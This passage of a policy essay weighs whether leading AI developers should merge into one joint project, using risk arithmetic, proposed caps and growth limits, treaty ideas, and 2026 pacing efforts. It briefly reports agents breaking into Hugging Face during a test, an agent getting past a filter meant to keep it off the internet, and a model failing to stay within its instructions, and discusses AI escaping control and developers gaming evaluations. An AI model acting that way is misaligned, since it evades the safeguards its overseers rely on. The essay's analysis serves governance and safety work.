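In reply to the argument about draws, Hadshar said that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that she worried more about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one in a world that also contained powerful aligned systems. Davidson argued that one good project might save the rest. It could find an alignment method that works at any scale and share it, produce convincing evidence that standard training leads to power-seeking AI, or show that a company can develop AI safely and still make money. He would rather have five projects of which two solve alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

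If three independent projects each have a 5% risk of failure and one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is 14.3%. If one success is enough to prevent it, all three have to fail, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. A single project carries a 5% risk on either view. Someone who is unsure which view is right should prefer three projects to one if they think there is more than about a 65% chance that one success is enough, even if merging wouldn't bring AI any earlier.

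The same calculation can include Hadshar's worry about a misaligned AI with no equals. If that AI's failure were three times as likely to end in catastrophe as a failure among aligned rivals, taking the risk of failure once instead of three times would no longer be an advantage.

Scher doubted that one good project would help much in practice. He put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk at 75% for a shared alignment method, 30% for the evidence of power-seeking, and 20% for the example of good practice, assuming each happened. To share an alignment method, companies would have to give valuable secrets to competitors, and he had seen little sign that they would. He also thought that an aligned AI wouldn't protect the world much if it arrived only three months before a misaligned one. Davidson answered that a company could use its aligned AI to test whether other systems were aligned,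 and that customers would benefit from choosing a safe one.

Davidson also thought that one good project would outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. That would favour keeping projects separate now and merging them later, whereas Forethought's 2026 note proposes starting the joint project fairly soon. When Scher later asked whether he had changed his mind, Davidson said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

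### State risks and step risks

Nick Bostrom, one of the three people who built the racing model, distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The distinction explains why people disagree so much about how much a lost year matters. A state risk is the danger of being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. The risk of an asteroid strike is an example, since each century without a defence adds to the total. A step risk is the danger of a particular transition. It depends mostly on how well prepared people are, and hurrying doesn't reduce it, as in Bostrom's example of running across a minefield.

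Building the first AI past the dangerous threshold is mainly a step risk, so losing a year of preparation increases it. But a delay also prolongs some state risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which a well-behaved advanced AI might help prevent. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the step risk by 20%, from 6.25% to 5%. Arriving a year earlier would then add 1.25 percentage points of risk. To offset that, advanced AI would have to remove other dangers amounting to at least 1.25% a year, which is a lot for a catastrophe comparable to losing control of AI.

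A race can also create a state risk. If several companies hold systems that a thief could use to cause a disaster, each month adds to the danger, and a merger that secured those systems would reduce it immediately. A merged project that delayed deployment to study its system would accept the same state risk in exchange for a lower step risk, so the best length of a pause depends on how secure the project is.

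How much step risk falls in a year depends on the work people do that year. If, as Davidson and Hadshar think, the most valuable work comes after human-level AI, losing a year well before then means giving up less risk reduction than losing an average year.

How much an earlier arrival raises the risk also depends on how much time remains. Suppose risk is inversely proportional to total preparation time. Arriving after two years instead of three would raise it by half, while arriving after nine years instead of ten would raise it by only a ninth. Pooling gives a one-time speedup of the same number of months however far away the threshold is, so people who expect dangerous AI soon have the most to lose from it. They also tend to worry most about racing, which may be why some of them support pooling and others oppose it.

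### What different beliefs imply

Each row of the last table describes someone who thinks a company in the race has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and who is considering whether three such companies should merge.

| Belief | Total risk if separate | Risk if merged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent, a year of preparation cuts risk by 20%, and merging brings AI 6 months earlier | 14.3% | 5.6% |
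| Failures are mostly shared (ρ = 0.9), a year halves the risk, and merging brings AI a year earlier | 5.9% | 10% |
| Failures are mostly shared, a year halves the risk, merging brings AI 6 months earlier, and racing causes half of each company's risk | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| One aligned project is enough to protect everyone, failures are independent, a year cuts risk by 20%, and merging brings AI 6 months earlier | 0.01% | 5.6% |

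Some of these beliefs are easier to check than others. If models from different developers misbehave in the same way on the same safety tests, their failures are probably shared, and merging the developers would do little to lower the risk by reducing their number. Safety researchers could also repeat a fixed set of tests on each new generation of models to estimate how much a year of work lowers the rate of dangerous behaviour at a given level of capability. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether one aligned AI would be enough to protect the world from a misaligned one, which is the belief that changes the answer most in the table.

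## Rules meant to keep a joint project from going faster

Pooled chips and secrets speed up AI only if the project's managers use them to build more capable systems as soon as they can. Supporters of merging have suggested several rules to prevent or delay this. Any such rule also has to account for outside developers, because a project that holds back while they carry on will lose its lead.

### Security first, then safety, then capability

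Brundage's rule sets the order of the coalition's work. The coalition would start with chips and data centres that even the most capable thieves couldn't steal a model from, which is the top level of a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Its members would then work together on safety, partly by attacking one another's systems to find weaknesses. They would pool compute, engineers and secrets to build more capable AI only after that, and only once they had merged their separate scaling policies into one and consulted the public on how much risk to take. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next tier of capability.

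Working on safety and security before pooling delays the speed-up but doesn't prevent it. Brundage expects progress to accelerate once pooling starts, and thinks it probably should if the safety and security work is going well. Pooling would gain about the same number of months whenever it began, but if it began later, security would be better and more safety research would be done by then.

Meanwhile the companies would keep racing, since nothing in the first two steps stops them. In the earlier example, the leading American company reaches the dangerous threshold in month 36. The secure chips that the plan relies on are not yet practical for frontier models, and the data centres to hold them would take years to build. If the first two steps took 36 months, the coalition would start pooling just as the leading company reached the threshold. This order of steps protects preparation time only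 if the coalition can finish the first two well before then.

It would also be hard to tell when a step was finished. Brundage says the steps will overlap in practice, with members negotiating the terms of pooling early on. He would build trust gradually, with one company giving 1% of its compute, another matching it, and the first then giving 3%. That makes joining less risky for each company, but it leaves no clear date by which anyone must show that the safety work is done. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests rules that could help, such as compulsory reports each time training compute passes a set level, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can call. Brundage would also let randomly chosen people make some decisions, because they would have no secret AI programme of their own to protect.

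### A ban on outsiders and a cap on training runs

*Taking control*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes different rules for training runs of different sizes. Anyone could do small runs. For larger ones, developers would have to show MAGIC, or a regulator it had certified, that the system was safe. Only MAGIC could do runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that these could be done safely. Miotti and Wasil contrast this with the companies' own scaling policies, under which development continues until testers find a danger.

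This rule removes the speed-up more completely than the order of steps does, because MAGIC has no deadline for going further. It depends on the cap holding and on MAGIC's managers judging their own evidence honestly.

The cap would be hard to police because it is so low. With the chip speed and utilisation that Berg and Ho assumed, about 145 H100 chips, or 18 ordinary AI servers, could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching the cap in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI in the same time would take 145,000 chips. Inspectors could enforce that higher cap by watching very large data centres, but 18 servers would fit in an office basement.

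Better methods would also weaken the cap by letting developers do more with the same compute. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute as MAGIC's cap allows. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, developers who obey the cap could match that run in about five years. They would probably take longer, because the cap would also rule out the large experiments that lead to many improvements. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small-scale work, they would need 15 years. Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but each cut would forbid smaller runs, which are easier to hide. Miotti and Wasil's cap would therefore give MAGIC somewhere between several years and a couple of decades, and its value depends on how MAGIC uses that time.

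### A limit on yearly growth

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for the leading developers to coordinate in one of two ways. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with an international agency backing the agreement. They offered the limit as an alternative to merging, but a joint project could also adopt it.

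Of all the rules, a limit on how much capabilities may rise each year answers the critics most directly. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, which is worth roughly 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying compute by 3.5, as a merger of the five leading developers would have done at the end of 2025, is worth about 8 more. Under a limit of 17 points a year, the merged project could not use those 8 points. A limit of 10 would make it slower than the separate companies, so it would reach a threshold 50 points away in five years instead of three.

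Such limits are hard to apply because AI progress is hard to measure. An index averages many tests, so a model's hacking ability could improve sharply while its average stayed within the limit. Developers who wanted to keep going would also have a reason to get low scores, either by testing a model carelessly or by holding back an improvement in training methods until after the test. Compute is easier to measure, but OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less of it than GPT-4.5, so a limit on run size would have missed that advance.

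The developers never agreed to a limit like this, and their training runs kept growing. A company that accepted one alone would fall behind its competitors, which is the problem that merging is supposed to solve. The rule would be more realistic in an exclusive joint project, because only a developer that broke the law could get ahead of it.

### Restricting the kind of work

Another way to limit a joint project is to forbid it from doing some kinds of work. In a discussion of his and Hadshar's 2024 essay, Davidson suggested a single Western project that would do only pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text), safety assessment, and whatever post-training those two tasks required. More than five companies would then compete to turn the resulting model into products. No other Western developer could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so the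 companies would have no reason to race each other on pre-training.

Davidson's main aim was to stop one organisation from gaining too much power, and the proposal does little to limit speed. The project would still train its model on the pooled chips. Its permitted work would include building AI agents that do AI research, which are the most plausible way for a small head start to become a large one. Meanwhile, the companies outside would spend heavily on post-training, which can also bring large gains. The rule would help anyone who wants to slow AI down by giving a government a single pre-training schedule to control, but Davidson's version would need a growth limit as well.

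A project could instead avoid the most dangerous capabilities and use its chips for other things, such as medical research or better forecasting. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of IFP suggest something similar for private companies in a guest post on Noahpinion. They would set thresholds beyond which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

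This approach could turn pooled compute from a danger into an advantage, provided that managers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones. That is hard to do with programming, because skill at writing and testing code helps an AI system find security holes and improve its successors, but safety researchers and most paying customers also want that skill. A mandate that banned it would leave the project with little to sell and weaker tools for safety research. Without such a ban, the project would be free to work on the ability most likely to speed up the rest of AI development.

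### Whether states that can enforce a cap need to pool

Most of these rules fail if an outsider can overtake the project. To prevent that, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and what people are running on them. But governments that knew this could apply the same limit to every company, which would end the race without a merger. They wouldn't need a joint project to get ahead of anybody, and its pooled compute would only add to the risk that advanced AI arrives early.

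Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap without a merger. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, while people kept using today's safe applications. The research ban matters because better methods make a cap on scale less effective. The agreement also takes Scher's urn argument to its conclusion, since nobody would draw until it was safe. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026) argues for a ban because no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people. If that is correct, changing who builds the AI, or in what order,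 won't make it safe.

One critic of the "CERN for AI" idea argues that it distracts governments from a treaty. The critic thinks a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leaders, and that a research centre would change nobody's incentives, because the main things missing from AI safety are enforcement and political will. The critic would support a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause, but doubts that chief executives with such large egos would ever agree to it.

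The critic would start with red lines, which are things no developer may do or build, and then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check on states. Governments have agreed on the aim first and the details later in other cases. They signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and then tightened its controls as experts reviewed them, and the European Union passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold. The critic also thinks the idea has momentum. At a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to define levels of risk they would treat as intolerable, and at a later one in India the heads of three leading laboratories called for international oversight.

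A red-lines treaty pools no resources, so it can't speed up anyone's AI development. Its weakness is that companies would keep competing below the red lines. Several would probably reach each line at about the same time, so none would have a lead that gave it time to be cautious. The momentum toward a treaty is also weaker than it looks. Under the Seoul promise, each company writes its own thresholds, and the critic considers OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI inadequate. A chief executive also risks very little by calling for oversight at a summit.

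### The objection to an exempt project

Other critics accept a cap but object to exempting MAGIC from it. They argue that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an AI can escape from an international laboratory as easily as from a company, so there is no good place to set the cap. If anyone could safely exceed it, countries will want to do so for their own important projects. If exceeding it is dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't do so either. These critics also think the public would accept a rule that applies to everyone, but not one that lets a chosen group build what everybody else may not.

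MAGIC has better historical precedent on the last point. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states with nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them, and most countries have signed it. India, Pakistan and Israel did not sign, and each built nuclear weapons.

On safety, Miotti and Wasil would reply that MAGIC's exemption lets it build only what it has shown to be safe, whereas a company continues until testers object. But nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough, and the people judging it would include researchers who had joined MAGIC to build advanced AI. A project without rivals would still have less reason than a company to accept weak evidence, so it seems likely to pose less risk than a company, though more than a cap with no exceptions would.

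The stronger reply from supporters of a joint project is that a cap won't last. If better methods make it useless within 5 to 15 years, they argue, somebody has to learn to build safe advanced AI in that time, and a secure international laboratory is a better place to do it than several companies. Brundage adds that a joint project could attract members by sharing what it makes. It would also absorb discoveries from around the world while letting only some of its own leak out, and it could use its AI systems to look for signs of secret projects, such as scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

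These are good reasons for a joint laboratory under the cap, but they don't require a larger training run than anyone has done before. If the cap is reliable, the laboratory can take its time with modest models, as MAGIC would, but an unreliable cap means the project needs a big lead for protection, which it can get only by going faster. So the rules most likely to remove the speed-up need enforcement that would also make a merger least necessary.

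### Calls for pacing in 2026

In 2026, employees of AI companies began asking for a slowdown without a merger. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. Fist and Khan, writing on Noahpinion, think the evidence supports rapid progress towards automation, but find it less clear how much automation would speed up AI or how severe the risks are.

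They propose preparing without committing to anything. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. Among other things, they want any policy to avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, and to avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. An exclusive joint project would probably fail the second requirement, because it would work by concentrating resources.

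On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sought "an extra year or two". He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

If Amodei's plan worked, the extra year or two of preparation time would be more than the time lost by merging the five leading developers, which would bring the threshold forward by roughly six to eleven months. The companies would also stay separate. But the first step doesn't slow anyone down, because a company can carry on even if an evaluator inside it reports that it is going too fast. The extra time has to come from the industry agreeing on a pace, which runs into the same legal obstacle as a merger. Brundage notes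 that antitrust law has no exception for safety, so he suspects his own coalition would need special permission from governments.

Governments may not be ready to help much. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, wrote three days after Amodei that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI capabilities. Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met later that month. Before the meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had advised readers not to rely on the two leaders but not to rule them out. Reuters reported that the two agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a further exchange due by November. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither agreement limited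 how fast anyone could develop AI.

### The companies' own pauses

Some companies had already paused parts of their work on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its report *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned run of this type until 28 August. Both steps followed a test in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic announced that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

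OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

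These pauses are evidence that a company can stop during a race. OpenAI stopped while its competitors kept working, and it gave up a planned release. However, each pause was meant to fix a failure the company had already found. The pauses with a known length lasted between two weeks and several weeks, whereas the joint project in the earlier example could spend a year studying a dangerous system. A company also chooses which work to stop, and OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training. The pauses therefore suggest that separate companies will stop to repair a fault, but they are weak evidence of whether those companies would wait a year for safety research to catch up.

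### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed plan of 2026 for slowing down without merging. It is a fictional scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others that describes what they call Plan A. Unlike the group's *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI would have fully automated AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040.

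Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how governments would control the pace of AI without pooling development. Existing American and Chinese companies would continue to train and sell their own models, and dozens more would catch up with them. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Training would take place there under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the most brilliant people, and spend the following years using AI systems at that level to solve alignment.

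The plan does pool research secrets, as a merger would. Companies would have to publish everything about their research except the model weights. By the earlier reasoning, full sharing makes each company's methods improve faster, so without the ceiling Plan A would speed AI up. Plan A expects companies to spend less on new methods once they can't keep them private, and the governments would steer progress towards larger training runs, which inspectors can see. Critics doubt that openness would discourage research. Progress sped up after Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

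Rules that limit the pace of AI development would be much easier to enforce if companies published all their research, because researchers at rival companies could spot violations themselves. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post, was written by a METR employee who had just spent months assessing the risk of AI escaping human control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to decide in advance what to ask, and the companies' lawyers reviewed the answers. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. The post says full publication would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose very valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The fallback is to place evaluators inside companies,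 as Amodei proposed. In METR's first exercise of that kind, a single employee spent three weeks inside a company and couldn't tell his own manager what he had found.

The cap on outsiders has the same weakness as MAGIC's, at a much larger scale. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China has 15% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% of its share is about 36,000 H100 equivalents. Those could do a training run half the size of Grok 4's in 100 days and break MAGIC's cap in about ten hours. By the plan's calculation, a hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That is one of the plan's reasons for not stopping altogether. Another is that treaties collapse, as American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons did, and a collapse would restart the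 race.

Plan A's proponents call a complete halt Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their view that a halt is better if the deal is stable and if more capable AI does little to help safety research, or adds more danger than help. They think even a well-run halt could plausibly give way to another race within a decade or so. Their reasoning resembles the case for a fast joint project, since both plans build powerful AI early so that people can study it, but Plan A adds a ceiling that applies to every developer.

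If the deal broke down, though, the world would have far more data centres than before and published methods to run on them. Larsen accepts that building data centres makes a failure of verification more harmful. The plan would address this by putting each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each country would then destroy its own chips rather than lose them. Davidson has questioned whether that threat would work. If it didn't, Plan A would end in the outcome that critics of merging fear, with more compute available and a race to use it.
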